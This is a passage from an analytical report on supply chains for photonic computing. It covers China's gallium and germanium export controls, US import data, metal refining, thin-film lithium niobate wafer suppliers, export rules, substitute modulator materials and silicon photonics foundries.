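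China suspended the second clause for one year in November 2025. It has now extended the suspension from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Alaska Native News's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January, so Beijing could let the ban return within weeks if talks fail.

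China's ban on exports to military users stayed in force throughout the suspension, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), and so did the export licensing requirement introduced in 2023. An American company that sells lasers to both data centres and the Pentagon may therefore have to show which customer its gallium is for.

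The suspension released almost no gallium. Chinese customs data show no shipments of the metal to the United States since June 2023. China approved the first shipment since then around the time of the Trump–Xi meeting in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026). It was for less than a tonne, about 5% of what American manufacturers report using in a year. These dates suggest that the December 2024 ban had little effect on direct gallium sales, because the licensing system had already stopped them. Traders described an effective prohibition at the time, according to Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls*.

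China can cut off a country without announcing a ban like the one it imposed on the United States. It stopped sending either metal to Japan in early 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan and security. In June, Nurmamat (2026) reported in *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* that gallium exports had resumed in May with a shipment of 6 tonnes, but germanium exports were still on hold. Japan was the only country to receive Chinese gallium in May. In April, China had exported three kilograms of gallium worldwide.

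### Did the United States run short?

*Gallium*, Schnebele's USGS summary, estimates that China produced 900 tonnes of primary gallium (metal newly extracted from ore) in 2025, while Russia produced 6 and Japan 3. These amounts give a Herfindahl index by country of about 9,800, close to the 10,000 of a complete monopoly.

The figures for germanium are much less certain. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) puts China's share of refined output at 77% in 2023, but this figure relies on an assumed world total of 200 tonnes, based on 2020 data. Other estimates put the share at 60% or 68%. Under any of these estimates, the market is highly concentrated, because China's share alone adds between 3,600 and 5,900 points to the index.

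The US data, drawn from Schnebele and Tolcin, show different effects for the two metals:

| United States | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal imports, kg | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Gallium arsenide wafer imports, kg | 424,000 | 163,000 | 152,000 | 110,000 |
| Reported gallium consumption, kg | 19,700 | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
| Average gallium import price, $/kg | 432 | 365 | 439 | 580 |
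| Germanium metal imports, kg | 14,000 | 22,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
| Germanium dioxide imports, kg of germanium | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| Germanium metal price in Europe, $/kg | 1,294 | 1,392 | 1,991 | 4,100 |

Gallium metal imports more than doubled in the year of the ban. Germanium metal imports fell by two thirds, which Tolcin attributes to the ban, and the metal's price doubled.

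*Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026), by two researchers at India's Takshashila Institution, concludes that China raised American costs without gaining lasting leverage. The paper examines whether American consumption fell, whether buyers found other suppliers or materials, and how far prices rose. It judges China successful if consumption falls because of the controls and buyers cannot find substitutes. It counts higher prices as a success only if they don't attract new producers.

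Their case is stronger for gallium. Reported consumption in 2025 was close to its 2022 level. China's share of US gallium metal imports fell from 55% in 2016–19 to 18% in 2021–24, and much of that drop came before the controls.

But the consumption figure covers only use by US manufacturers, about 19 tonnes a year. CSIS estimates that the total could reach 200 tonnes if it included the gallium in imported wafers, magnets and LEDs. A shortage at a foreign factory that supplies American companies would not show up in the smaller figure. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by 74% between 2022 and 2025, and Kumar and Kotasthane link the first drop to China's licences. Yet China had supplied less than 5% of those wafers. The import totals don't show whether wafer makers elsewhere lacked Chinese gallium or their customers wanted fewer wafers.

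The evidence that American consumption held up is weaker for germanium, because the USGS no longer publishes a consumption figure. Kumar and Kotasthane infer that it did from higher dioxide imports, earlier stockpiling, recycling and the government's reserve. However, net imports of metal and dioxide fell from about 23 tonnes in 2024 to 17 tonnes in 2025, the lowest in at least five years. Recycling and stocks may have made up the difference, but there are no reliable figures for either.

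Export controls also explain only part of the price of germanium. Inside China, where buyers need no export licence, the price of germanium ingots rose from 13,600 yuan per kilogram at the end of 2025 to 29,500 yuan in mid-November 2026, according to 东方财富网's *涨价超100% 这一战略金属大爆发 A股公司稀缺（名单）* (2026). 金融界's *国盛证券：出口管制筑牢锗供给壁垒 AI+航天打开需求增量* (2026) reports a forecast that world demand in 2026 would exceed new production by 40 to 50 tonnes, partly because of AI and satellites. The forecast comes from a stockbroker's note that recommends germanium producers, so it may be too high.

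Even a complete cut-off would do limited damage to the American economy. Kumar and Kotasthane cite a USGS estimate of $3.4 billion for a ban on both metals, while CSIS cites a USGS estimate of $8 billion for gallium alone. The larger figure is about 0.03% of US output and just over 1% of the loss Fishman cites for a 30% cut in neodymium.

### Chinese gallium by way of other countries

The United States imported 25 tonnes of gallium metal in 2025, while the world outside China produced about 9 tonnes of primary gallium. At least 16 tonnes must have come from recycled scrap, old stocks or Chinese metal that passed through another country. CSIS reports that Japanese refiners get about 60% of their raw material from China and the rest from scrap, much of which presumably began as Chinese gallium. American buyers have diversified who refines their gallium much more than where it originally comes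 from.

For years this trade was mostly open. In April 2025, S&P Global quoted an analyst who said that China used to tolerate re-exports but had since mapped the countries involved, chiefly Japan and South Korea. Customs records may also count metal purified in those countries as Japanese or Korean. American trade data show only 1.1 tonnes of gallium and 4.5 tonnes of germanium of declared Chinese origin between the start of licensing and the ban.

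The best evidence of deliberate evasion is for antimony, a third metal under the same ban. Thailand and Mexico became two of China's top three antimony customers in early 2025, although each has only one antimony smelter, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How US buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025). According to the same article, American imports of gallium and germanium would match or exceed their pre-ban levels in 2025. Gallium imports did, but combined imports of germanium metal and dioxide ended the year 25% lower.

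China began a campaign against smuggling in May 2025. Offenders risk fines, export bans and, in serious cases, more than five years in prison, and sellers can be liable if they fail to check who the final user is, according to Infomarine's *How US buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban*. By early 2024, gallium cost nearly twice as much outside China as inside, and the gap later widened. This suggests that enforcement has some effect, because traders would have closed the gap if they could move the metal freely across the border.

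### Thirty-one grams in a wafer

The mass of a metal in a wafer is

m = π r² × t × ρ × w

where r is the wafer's radius, t the thickness of the material, ρ its density and w the metal's share of its weight. Take a gallium arsenide wafer 150 millimetres across and 0.675 millimetres thick. The compound has a density of 5.32 grams per cubic centimetre and is 48.2% gallium by weight:

m = π × 7.5² × 0.0675 × 5.32 × 0.482 ≈ 31 grams

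That gallium cost about $18 at the average import price in 2025. Imported gallium arsenide wafers were worth roughly $1,090 per kilogram that year, so a wafer of this weight would have cost about $69, about a quarter of it for the gallium.

Gallium has become much more expensive since. CyprusNews.eu's *Γάλλιο: Νέες τιμές αναφοράς από τη Fastmarkets στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) reported that the price was rising towards $3,000 in June. If that is the price per kilogram, the same wafer would contain about $92 of gallium, more than the wafer itself cost in 2025. But if one wafer yields 20,000 small lasers, the increase would add less than half a cent to the cost of each.

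A silicon photonic chip needs far less metal. Half a micrometre of germanium across an entire 300-millimetre wafer weighs

m = π × 15² × 0.00005 × 5.32 ≈ 0.19 grams

and would have cost less than 80 cents in 2025. The detectors cover only a small part of a real wafer, although much of the germane gas goes to waste as the layer grows. Even if nine tenths of the germanium were lost, a million fully coated wafers would take about 2 tonnes, or 1% of world production.

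Chipmakers can therefore pay ten times the usual price with little effect on their products. When supply falls, buyers that use more metal per dollar of sales, such as makers of infrared lenses, will tend to cut back first. A general shortage is therefore a poor way to stop photonic computing, and a government that wanted to stop it would have to refuse licences to particular buyers or uses.

Small quantities also make stockpiling cheap. The 19 tonnes of gallium that American manufacturers use in a year would fill about 3 cubic metres and have cost $11 million in 2025. CSIS recommends a government reserve of 50 tonnes, which would cost $29 million at that price and $150 million at $3,000 per kilogram. It estimates gallium's shelf life at one year, so the reserve's managers would have to keep replacing or repurifying the metal. A photonics company could store several years' supply in one room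 if it bought the gallium before supplies were cut off.

A tonne of gallium would fit in an oil drum, so border inspections are unlikely to catch a determined smuggler. The Chinese government has a better chance of catching smugglers by comparing what plants produce with what they sell. USGS counts 16 gallium plants and 8 germanium plants in China.

### Why refining matters more than ore

Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. Schnebele puts the gallium in the world's bauxite at more than a million tonnes, equal to over a thousand years of current production. China dominates gallium production because its alumina refineries have the equipment to recover the metal.

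These refineries dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda and reuse the liquid, in which gallium builds up. Operators pass the liquid through a resin that binds gallium, wash the gallium off and extract the metal with an electric current. One Chinese company, Sunresin, makes as much as 90% of the world's supply of this resin, according to CSIS. China added the extraction technology to its export controls in 2025, and CSIS's industry sources said that resin exports had stopped. Other extraction methods cost more.

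New gallium producers will have to replace the resin or accept higher costs, which complicates an important part of Kumar and Kotasthane's argument. They contrast gallium, which other countries know how to produce and could make if prices stayed high, with advanced lithography machines, which few could copy. Gallium recovery is still easier to copy than lithography.

The first product is about 99.99% pure, and makers of lasers and chips generally need at least 99.9999%. Refiners exploit the fact that many impurities prefer to stay in the liquid when a metal freezes. If the solid takes up only a fraction k of an impurity, n rounds of partial freezing ideally reduce its concentration from C₀ to

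C = kⁿ C₀

With k = 0.1, two rounds cut impurities from 100 parts per million to 1, the difference between those two grades. Germanium refiners use a related method, zone refining, in which a narrow molten band moves along a solid bar and carries impurities to one end. Chemical companies then have to convert the germanium into germane for chips or germanium tetrachloride for fibre.

China makes only about half of the world's high-purity gallium. Other countries can purify the metal but lack raw gallium. The United States has one company, in New York, that refines imported gallium and scrap. A reserve of raw gallium would be useful only if that company or a foreign refiner could process it quickly. Smuggled raw gallium also has to go through a refiner, and that refiner risks losing its legal Chinese supply if officials trace the sale. Beijing and Washington can therefore track gallium better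 at refiners than at the border.

New producers could weaken China's hold within a few years. In mid-2025, CSIS counted projects that might add up to 170 tonnes a year outside China, including plants in Canada, Australia, Germany and Kazakhstan. Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026) reports that the Greek company Metlen plans to start producing gallium in 2027 and reach 50 tonnes a year by 2028. Metlen has sold about a quarter of its planned output to an American technology company, according to Semiconductor Today's *Greece-based METLEN signs long-term commercial gallium supply agreement*. That would be about 12 tonnes a year, nearly two thirds of what American manufacturers report using.

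These projects may not survive if prices fall. Chinese plants used little more than half of their capacity in 2025 and could produce another 700 tonnes a year without new construction, which is four times the output of all the new projects combined. A glut of cheap gallium around 2010 drove most producers outside China out of business over the following decade. Long-term contracts offer some protection, and the developer of a scrap-recovery plant in Texas has been negotiating guaranteed minimum prices with its customer. Metlen has found American and Japanese buyers more willing than European buyers to sign long-term contracts.

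## Is thin-film lithium niobate a bottleneck, and who makes it?

One Chinese company dominates sales of thin-film lithium niobate (TFLN) wafers, but most photonic computers don't use them, and a closely related crystal, lithium tantalate, now performs about as well. To make the wafers, manufacturers slice a film less than a micrometre thick off a lithium niobate crystal and bond it to a wafer. China leads in this step, but the ingredients are easy to buy and several countries grow the crystal. With gallium and germanium, by contrast, China's power starts with the raw metal.

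### How a voltage changes light

A modulator encodes an electrical signal onto a beam of light. Many fast modulators are Mach–Zehnder modulators, which split the beam between two paths and then recombine it. The output is bright when the two waves arrive in step and dark when one lags by half a wavelength, because the waves then cancel. The voltage needed to switch the output from bright to dark is called the half-wave voltage. A low half-wave voltage saves energy, because processors run at about 1 volt and anything higher requires an amplifier.

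In lithium niobate an electric field E changes the refractive index n, the factor by which the crystal slows light. The size of the change is

Δn = ½ n³ r E

where r is a constant of the material. Physicists call this the linear electro-optic effect, or Pockels effect. Silicon lacks it because its crystal is symmetric. Reversing the field would have to produce the same change in n, which rules out any change proportional to the field.

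Lithium niobate has n ≈ 2.14 and r ≈ 31 picometres per volt. One volt across a gap of 5 micrometres therefore changes n by only 0.00003, and light with a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres must travel about 2.5 centimetres to fall half a wavelength behind. Designers halve that distance by slowing the light in one path and speeding it up in the other. For such a device, voltage V and length L trade off as

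V × L = λG / (2n³rΓ)

where λ is the wavelength, G the gap between the electrodes and Γ a number, usually well below one, for how well the field overlaps the light. The film's main advantage is a smaller G. Behzadfar, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Ultimate Performance of Thin-Film Lithium Niobate Mach-Zehnder Modulators*, explain that it squeezes light into about a thirtieth of the area that older waveguides in solid crystal needed, so the electrodes can sit a few micrometres apart.

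Silicon modulators instead push electrons and holes into or out of the light's path. Per millimetre, silicon responds to a volt about as strongly as lithium niobate, but the charges take time to move and they absorb light. At a typical loss of 10 decibels per centimetre, a one-centimetre silicon modulator would lose 90% of its light, whereas a good TFLN waveguide of that length loses about 2%. Engineers therefore keep silicon modulators to a few millimetres and accept a higher voltage. The modulators' bandwidth, the highest signal frequency they can follow well, is typically 30 to 50 gigahertz (GHz).

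A long modulator has its own cost, because the electrical signal must keep pace with the light beside it. If the two waves have refractive indices that differ by D, Behzadfar and colleagues give the bandwidth as roughly

f = 0.60 c / (D × L)

where c is the speed of light. With D = 0.1 and a length of 1 centimetre, f is 180 GHz, and doubling the length halves it. Resistance in the electrodes takes away more. A record bandwidth or a record voltage therefore means little unless both come from the same device.

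### Which photonic computers use it?

The need for TFLN depends mostly on how often the weights change. In a large array, each weight can stay fixed while many inputs pass through, so a slow silicon component, such as a tiny heater beside the waveguide, can set it. Only the inputs need fast modulators, which can also be silicon. Lightmatter's processor and Lightelligence's PACE machine both use silicon photonics. Microsoft's analogue optical computer sends micro-LED light through a liquid-crystal panel and doesn't need lithium niobate either.

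Other designs do the multiplications one after another. Chinese and Canadian researchers have built one with two TFLN modulators in a row. The first sets the beam's brightness according to an input, the second dims the beam according to a weight, and a detector adds up the light over many clock ticks. The pair does 60 billion multiplications a second at 60 billion ticks a second, while a 128 × 128 array does about 16 trillion at only 1 billion ticks. The serial design needs far fewer parts, but its performance depends entirely on modulator speed, so it needs TFLN or something equally fast.

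The German company Q.ANT also builds its processors in TFLN, partly to save power. A heater draws current for as long as it holds a weight, while an electrode on lithium niobate draws almost none. But lithium niobate tends to drift under a steady voltage, so the weight slowly changes unless the machine corrects it.

### From crystal to chip

Manufacturers melt lithium and niobium oxides together at about 1,250 degrees Celsius, dip in a seed crystal and slowly pull out a cylindrical crystal. They use a strong electric field to align the crystal's internal polarity, then cut it into wafers. Phone makers have used such crystals in radio filters for decades, so this step is mature.

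To make a film, a manufacturer fires helium ions into the wafer. The ions weaken a layer of the crystal at a depth set by their energy. The manufacturer then bonds the wafer face down to glass-coated silicon and heats the pair until the helium forms bubbles and the crystal splits along the weak layer. The film stays on the silicon, and more heating and polishing repair the damage and even out the thickness. A film 0.6 micrometres thick on a 6-inch wafer contains only about 50 milligrams of lithium niobate, and the manufacturer can polish and reuse the rest of the crystal.

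Heating is the risky part because lithium niobate expands about six times as much as silicon along one axis. If a 6-inch pair of wafers warms by 200 degrees, the crystal would expand over a third of a millimetre more than the silicon, enough to crack it. The two surfaces must also be smooth to less than a nanometre, or they won't bond everywhere. Quantum Computing Inc.'s *Thin Film Lithium Niobate (TFLN)* (2024) says that the wafers come from China because splitting off the film is so difficult. The company runs its own TFLN chip factory in Arizona and has an interest in American support for the industry, but the physics supports its explanation.

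Chip factories then etch waveguides into the film. The fluorine gases used to etch silicon would leave behind lithium fluoride, which does not evaporate, so factories usually bombard the film with argon ions instead. Stray lithium can also ruin transistors, so silicon foundries are reluctant to let lithium near their equipment.

In November 2026 a Chinese and Swiss team described another obstacle, previously unnoticed in these devices (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Unlocking scalable manufacturing of high-performance integrated electro-optic circuits via substrate engineering*). They worked with lithium tantalate, which factories process in much the same way as lithium niobate. The plasmas (electrically charged gases) used in volume production give off ultraviolet light, which leaves positive charges trapped in the glass under the film. These charges attract electrons to the surface of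 the silicon below, and the electrons form a conducting sheet that weakens the electrical signal. A 7-millimetre modulator on an ordinary wafer lost half its response near 10 GHz. An identical one kept more than half its response past 67 GHz on a wafer with an extra silicon layer that traps the electrons. This layer has to be added before the film, so wafer makers hold some of the know-how for fast modulators, and a newcomer that copied only the slicing would lack it.

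Still, others have managed the slicing. The research centre Silicon Austria Labs made an 8-inch TFLN wafer entirely in its own cleanroom in Villach, according to Optica's *SAL Unveils First 8-Inch TFLN Wafer for Scalable Integrated Photonics* (2025). This shows that the laboratory knows the method, but a commercial supplier has to repeat it thousands of times with few rejects, and no wafer maker publishes its reject rate.

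### Who sells the crystals, the wafers and the chips?

Bulk crystal is the least concentrated of the three. Japanese companies such as Shin-Etsu Chemical and Yamaju Ceramics have long grown it, and so have Chinese companies such as TDG. The British-owned company G&H makes bulk wafers in the United States. Jack Holloway of the defence company Raytheon said in Cushman's *Raytheon, G&H to develop US source for key material for defence applications* that lithium and niobium are available on the world market, including from American allies.

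For film wafers, though, Holloway said that a single Chinese manufacturer dominates the international market. He didn't name it, but he almost certainly meant NANOLN, the trade name of Jinan Jingzheng Electronics, a private company in Shandong province. Craft's company-database entry, *NanoLN*, dates the company's founding to 2010 and lists films of lithium niobate and lithium tantalate among its products. In *Quantum's Industrial Moment*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Vidal Bustamante and Burke (2026) also write that American users get the material largely from China. Quantum Computing Inc. has warned investors that the few makers of TFLN wafers and chips are mostly in China and elsewhere in East Asia, according to *What Quantum Computing Inc. told the SEC could break it*.

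No reliable figure for NANOLN's market share exists, and the estimates sold by market research firms conflict. But a share large enough to be called dominant would be at least 43%, which alone puts the Herfindahl index above 1,800, the threshold for high concentration. MarketPublishers' *Global TFLN Wafer Market Research Report 2026(Status and Outlook)* lists Shanghai Novel Si, Japan's NGK Insulators and Partow Technologies among the other suppliers, so buyers have alternatives, though perhaps not for large volumes.

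Prices are just as uncertain. MarketPublishers' *Global Lithium Niobate Crystals Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* puts an 8-inch TFLN wafer at $2,500–3,500 and a 6-inch bulk wafer at $350–500. Its price per kilogram for the film implies a layer 40 micrometres thick, at least forty times the real thickness, so its wafer prices may be unreliable too. If they are roughly right, the wafer is a small expense. HyperLight (2025), an American TFLN company, fits more than 500 transmitter chips on an 8-inch wafer, so the wafer would cost $5 to $7 per chip. A buyer in a shortage could pay several times that.

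HyperLight is also the furthest along in making chips. In March 2025 it described its 6-inch line as the only qualified high-volume TFLN line. That line is at Wavetek, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese foundry UMC, and in March 2026 HyperLight announced that UMC would add production on 8-inch wafers. Its investors now include UMC's venture arm, Foxconn and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, which led an $80 million funding round that closed in June. Optics & Photonics News' *TFLN* (2026), co-written by HyperLight's chief executive, says the technology has moved from the laboratory to high-volume manufacturing. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but UMC's commitment supports it. HyperLight named its factories but not its wafer supplier when it announced the partnership. If the wafers come from Jinan, HyperLight's chips depend on Chinese export policy even though they are designed in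 Massachusetts and made in Taiwan.

China has built its own chip capacity. In June 2025 CHIPX, a photonics institute that Shanghai Jiao Tong University runs in nearby Wuxi, completed a line that can process 12,000 six-inch wafers a year. *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips*, from the German China-research institute MERICS, calls the line the first of its kind in the world, but HyperLight's announcement three months earlier seems to contradict that. MERICS also stresses that CHIPX is still a research line. At HyperLight's chip density, the line could make about 3.4 million transmitter chips a year, but only if it ran at full capacity and every chip worked.

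Western controls on chipmaking tools do little to hinder CHIPX. The light-carrying strip in Cai and colleagues' modulator is 1.5 micrometres wide, which is wide enough to print with older lithography machines, and China has plenty of those. MERICS sees this as one reason for Beijing's interest in photonic chips.

European lines are smaller. Q.ANT makes its processors with the Stuttgart institute IMS CHIPS on a converted line that can make about 1,000 wafers a year. The German research institute Fraunhofer IOF offers shared production runs, in which several customers split one wafer (*Lithium niobate integrated optics*). The Swiss company CCRAFT sells foundry services. Each of these could serve a start-up but not supply a data-centre market.

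The United States is paying for alternatives. RTX (2026), Raytheon's parent company, announced in February that the Air Force Research Laboratory had hired Raytheon to develop a process for TFLN wafers. G&H was to take over the process early in 2026 and begin low-rate production. Another Air Force contract, worth $8.8 million according to Defense Daily, pays a Delaware company to develop wafer processes until September 2027. Quantum Computing Inc. opened its chip factory in Tempe, Arizona, in 2025 (*Quantum Computing Inc. opens thin-film lithium niobate fab for photonic chips*, 2025), but its chairman told investors that the site is not meant for large-scale commercial production (MarketBeat, 2026). If G&H's process works, American defence companies could have a domestic source within a year or two. Replacing NANOLN in the commercial market would take longer, because G&H would also have to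 match NANOLN's price and volume.

### What do export rules cover?

American and European export rules classify modulators by performance, whatever crystal they contain. The American entry, 3A001.i, covers electro-optic modulators for analogue signals and uses half-wave voltage as one of its measures (Federal Register, 2020). The European Union's list has a matching entry because both follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty countries agree on what to control. The entry could apply to modulators in photonic computers because they set analogue brightness levels, whereas those in data-centre links carry digital signals. In 2020, exporters could still ship modulators covered by the entry to many countries under a licence exception.

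The Chinese announcements that restrict indium phosphide, gallium and germanium don't cover lithium niobate. China also keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the July 2025 version. The catalogue applies to know-how, so an entry on crystal growth or film slicing would make it hard for a Chinese company to build a plant abroad but would not stop it from selling finished wafers.

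Raytheon still gets its TFLN wafers from China, but through importers, so it is harder for Beijing to see who uses them. An export licence requirement would change that, and China's commerce ministry could impose one with immediate effect by adding TFLN wafers to its control list, as it did with indium phosphide.

### What could replace it?

Plain silicon is the easiest substitute, and it keeps improving. In 2023 researchers at Peking University built a silicon modulator with a bandwidth of 110 GHz, using a structure that slows light. Indium phosphide modulators are also fast. In 2020 the Japanese company NTT reported one with a half-wave voltage of 1.5 volts and a bandwidth of 80 GHz. But indium phosphide wafers are the scarcest in photonics, and anyone who switches to them has to compete for that supply.

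Barium titanate responds to a voltage much more strongly than lithium niobate. Its largest electro-optic constant, measured in thin films, is around 900 picometres per volt. In 2019 an IBM team built a modulator that needed 0.2 volts for a length of one centimetre, about a tenth of the usual TFLN figure, although the waveguide lost around 6 decibels per centimetre. Manufacturers grow barium titanate films directly on silicon, so they don't need ion slicing. The quantum computing company PsiQuantum makes its own films in California.

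The fastest modulators so far combine organic polymers with metal waveguides. They have reached bandwidths near 1,000 GHz, but the metal absorbs most of the light. Polymers also have not yet been shown to survive years of heat inside a computer.

Lithium tantalate is the closest match. The table compares devices that researchers have built:

| Modulator | Length | Half-wave voltage | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
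| Lithium niobate, waveguide close to one electrode | 5 mm | 6.6 V | 170 GHz (extrapolated) |
| Lithium niobate, segmented or thickened electrodes | varies | under 2 V | about 100–160 GHz |
| Lithium tantalate, electron-trapping wafer | 7 mm | 4.55 V | over 67 GHz |
| Lithium tantalate, electron-trapping wafer | 17 mm | 2.47 V | 16 GHz |
| Lithium tantalate, silicon removed underneath | 8 mm | 5.1 V | 110 GHz |

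The niobate figures come from earlier experiments that Behzadfar and colleagues review. Their own main result, 0.84 volts at 219 GHz, comes from a simulation of an unbuilt device with an air gap beneath the waveguide and glycerol on top. The first two tantalate rows are from Cai and colleagues, who measured a loss of about 0.1 decibels per centimetre, as low as in good TFLN. The last tantalate row is from Li, Kotz and colleagues (2026), who sent 460 gigabits per second through the modulator described in *Broadband suspended lithium tantalate Mach–Zehnder modulator*.

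Lithium niobate still has an advantage over lithium tantalate when a device needs both low voltage and high bandwidth, but the gap is narrowing. *Low voltage and high-bandwidth thin-film lithium tantalate modulator* (2026) describes an 18-millimetre device on fused silica glass with a bandwidth of 64 GHz. It carried 440 gigabits per second, comparable to the best TFLN modulators. Li and colleagues add that tantalate drifts less under a steady voltage and tolerates stronger light. Both properties would help a photonic computer that has to keep its weights constant.

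A company that moved from niobate to tantalate could keep much of its design, since the two crystals have similar refractive indices and respond almost equally to a voltage, but it would have to adjust the electrodes and requalify the chip. Its wafers could come from outside China. The French company Soitec makes tantalate films, which phone filters already use in large numbers, although photonic chips need a thicker glass layer and a different cut of crystal. Chinese suppliers are also well placed to provide tantalate. NANOLN sells the films, and three of the eleven researchers behind the electron-trapping wafer work at a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shanghai.

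## Which factories can make silicon photonic chips?

Most photonic computers guide light through plain silicon rather than lithium niobate or tantalate. At least six companies make silicon photonic chips in volume, or have begun to, at plants in the United States, Israel, Japan, Taiwan, Singapore and France. Printing the optical circuits doesn't require EUV machines, and China can do it too. But a photonic processor also contains billions of transistors, which still work better when made on an advanced production line.

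### Why older production lines are good enough

A silicon chip carries light in waveguides, which are thin strips of silicon surrounded by glass. The wavelength sets their size. Silicon has a refractive index of about 3.5, so light of 1,550 nanometres shortens inside it to

λ / n = 1,550 / 3.5 ≈ 440 nanometres

If a strip is much narrower than half of that, most of the light travels in the glass and leaks away at bends. If the strip is much too wide, the light can take several paths at different speeds, which blurs the signal. Designers usually make the strip 450 to 500 nanometres wide and 220 thick. Smaller transistors are generally cheaper and use less energy, but a waveguide of that size would not work.

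The finest line that a lithography machine can print is roughly

d = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the machine's own light, NA describes how wide a cone of light its lens collects, and k is about 0.4 in ordinary production. A machine with 248-nanometre light and an NA of 0.8 prints lines of about 124 nanometres. With 193-nanometre light and an NA of 0.93, the limit is 83 nanometres. EUV light, at 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, reaches 16. Chipmakers have used 248-nanometre light since the 1990s, and it is fine enough for a waveguide. Some details, such as the pointed tips that pass light between a chip and a fibre, measure about 100 nanometres and need the better of the two older types.

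### What is hard instead

Rough edges scatter light out of the waveguide. The loss grows with the square of the roughness, so a factory that reduces the bumps from 2 nanometres to 1 cuts the scattering to a quarter. Over a path of L centimetres with a loss of α decibels per centimetre, the fraction of light that survives is

T = 10^(−αL/10)

At a loss of 2 decibels per centimetre, 10% of the light survives a 5-centimetre path, compared with 56% at 0.5 decibels per centimetre. Many designs also pick out one colour of light with a ring-shaped waveguide. An error of 1 nanometre in the waveguide's width shifts that colour by roughly 1 nanometre, enough to move it onto a neighbouring channel. Designers correct the shift with tiny heaters, which use power. The best production lines reduce such errors with immersion lithography, which prints through a film of water. An old factory can still make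 photonic chips, but they may lose more light and need more power to correct colour shifts.

Germanium detectors are also difficult to make. The atoms in germanium sit about 4% further apart than those in silicon, so germanium grown on silicon has defects. The defects let a little current leak even in the dark, which adds noise to every sum that a photonic computer reads out. Germanium also melts at 938 degrees Celsius, below the temperature of some steps in silicon processing, so the factory has to finish those steps before adding the germanium.

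Then someone has to attach the laser. If its beam and the waveguide's have the same radius w, and the two are out of line by a distance d, the fraction of light that gets across is

η = exp(−d² / w²)

An alignment error of 1 micrometre loses 36% of the light from a typical laser, whose spot has a radius of 1.5 micrometres. With a fibre, whose spot has a radius of about 5 micrometres, the same error loses only 4%. But the fibre's spot is about twenty times as wide as the waveguide, so the chip needs a structure that widens the beam before it reaches the fibre.

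Some manufacturers avoid the alignment by bonding unfinished indium phosphide to the silicon and making the laser in place. Intel told an industry conference in October that it has the only high-volume factory that can do this on 12-inch silicon wafers (Hsiao 2026, *Intel says it is the only high-volume fab for 12-inch InP silicon*). The Israeli foundry Tower also ships chips with built-in lasers in high volume, for the designer NewPhotonics (Semiconductor Today, *NewPhotonics and Tower begin high-volume shipments of laser-integrated, serviceable optical engine PICs*). GlobalFoundries and the Dutch company SMART Photonics plan to offer a combined silicon and indium phosphide service to outside customers in 2027 (IO+ 2026, *SMART Photonics and GF launch unique photonics foundry*).

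Packaging can waste more chips than any earlier step. TSMC stacks an electronic chip on top of each photonic one to make an optical engine, the part that converts signals in co-packaged optics. Stockbrokers' estimates in 赵's *台积电PIC产能三年扩容30倍，CPO供应链迎来放量窗口* put 648 photonic chips on each wafer, so 10,000 wafers would hold about 6.5 million. If half of the stacking attempts succeed, the brokers expect about 2 million optical engines and, after further assembly losses, only about 390,000 shipped products, equal to 6% of the original number of chips. The brokers don't explain the whole drop, and yields usually improve with practice, but wafer counts are a poor guide to how many working products will come out.

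### Who makes them in volume?

| Company and home country | Silicon photonics plants | Wafer size | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower, Israel | Israel, United States, Japan | 200 and 300 mm | Sales of $1.1 billion a year targeted by late 2026 |
| GlobalFoundries, United States | New York, Singapore | 300 and 200 mm | About $500 million of sales in 2026 |
| TSMC, Taiwan | Taiwan | 300 mm | About 500 wafers a month in mid-2026 |
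| UMC, Taiwan | Singapore | 300 mm | First mass-produced wafers in July 2026 |
| STMicroelectronics, Switzerland | Crolles, France | 300 mm | Not published |
| Intel, United States | New Mexico | 300 mm | Not published |

Tower Semiconductor has grown the fastest. Its target for the fourth quarter of 2026 is equivalent to five times its silicon photonics sales for all of 2025, which were about $220 million, according to Globes' *Tower hiring 150 employees in Israel* (2026). Tower grew by spreading production across factories it already had. In late 2025, it told investors that its plant in San Antonio, Texas, would ship several thousand wafers that quarter and that its Israeli plant would follow in early 2026.

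GlobalFoundries added its Singapore line in November 2025 by buying Advanced Micro Foundry, a spin-off from a state research institute. The company then described itself as the largest specialist silicon photonics foundry by revenue (Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries acquires Advanced Micro Foundry to expand silicon photonics AI infrastructure portfolio*, 2025). Singapore's competition regulator nevertheless found that the merged company had a low market share and that customers had several other viable suppliers (The Business Times' *Competition watchdog greenlights GlobalFoundries acquisition of Advanced Micro Foundry*). The regulator was probably looking at a wider market, including companies that also make their own products. Even so, silicon photonics manufacturing is much less concentrated than the production of EUV machines or indium phosphide wafers.

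STMicroelectronics makes its silicon photonic chips on 300-millimetre wafers in Crolles and offers everything from foundry work alone to complete custom chips, according to Semiconductor Today's *ST to acquire PICadvanced, expanding its silicon photonics design and development*. UMC's first volume customer for silicon photonics is the Singapore designer SILITH, according to Semiconductor Today's *SILITH receives first mass-produced silicon photonics wafers from UMC’s Singapore 12-inch fab*.

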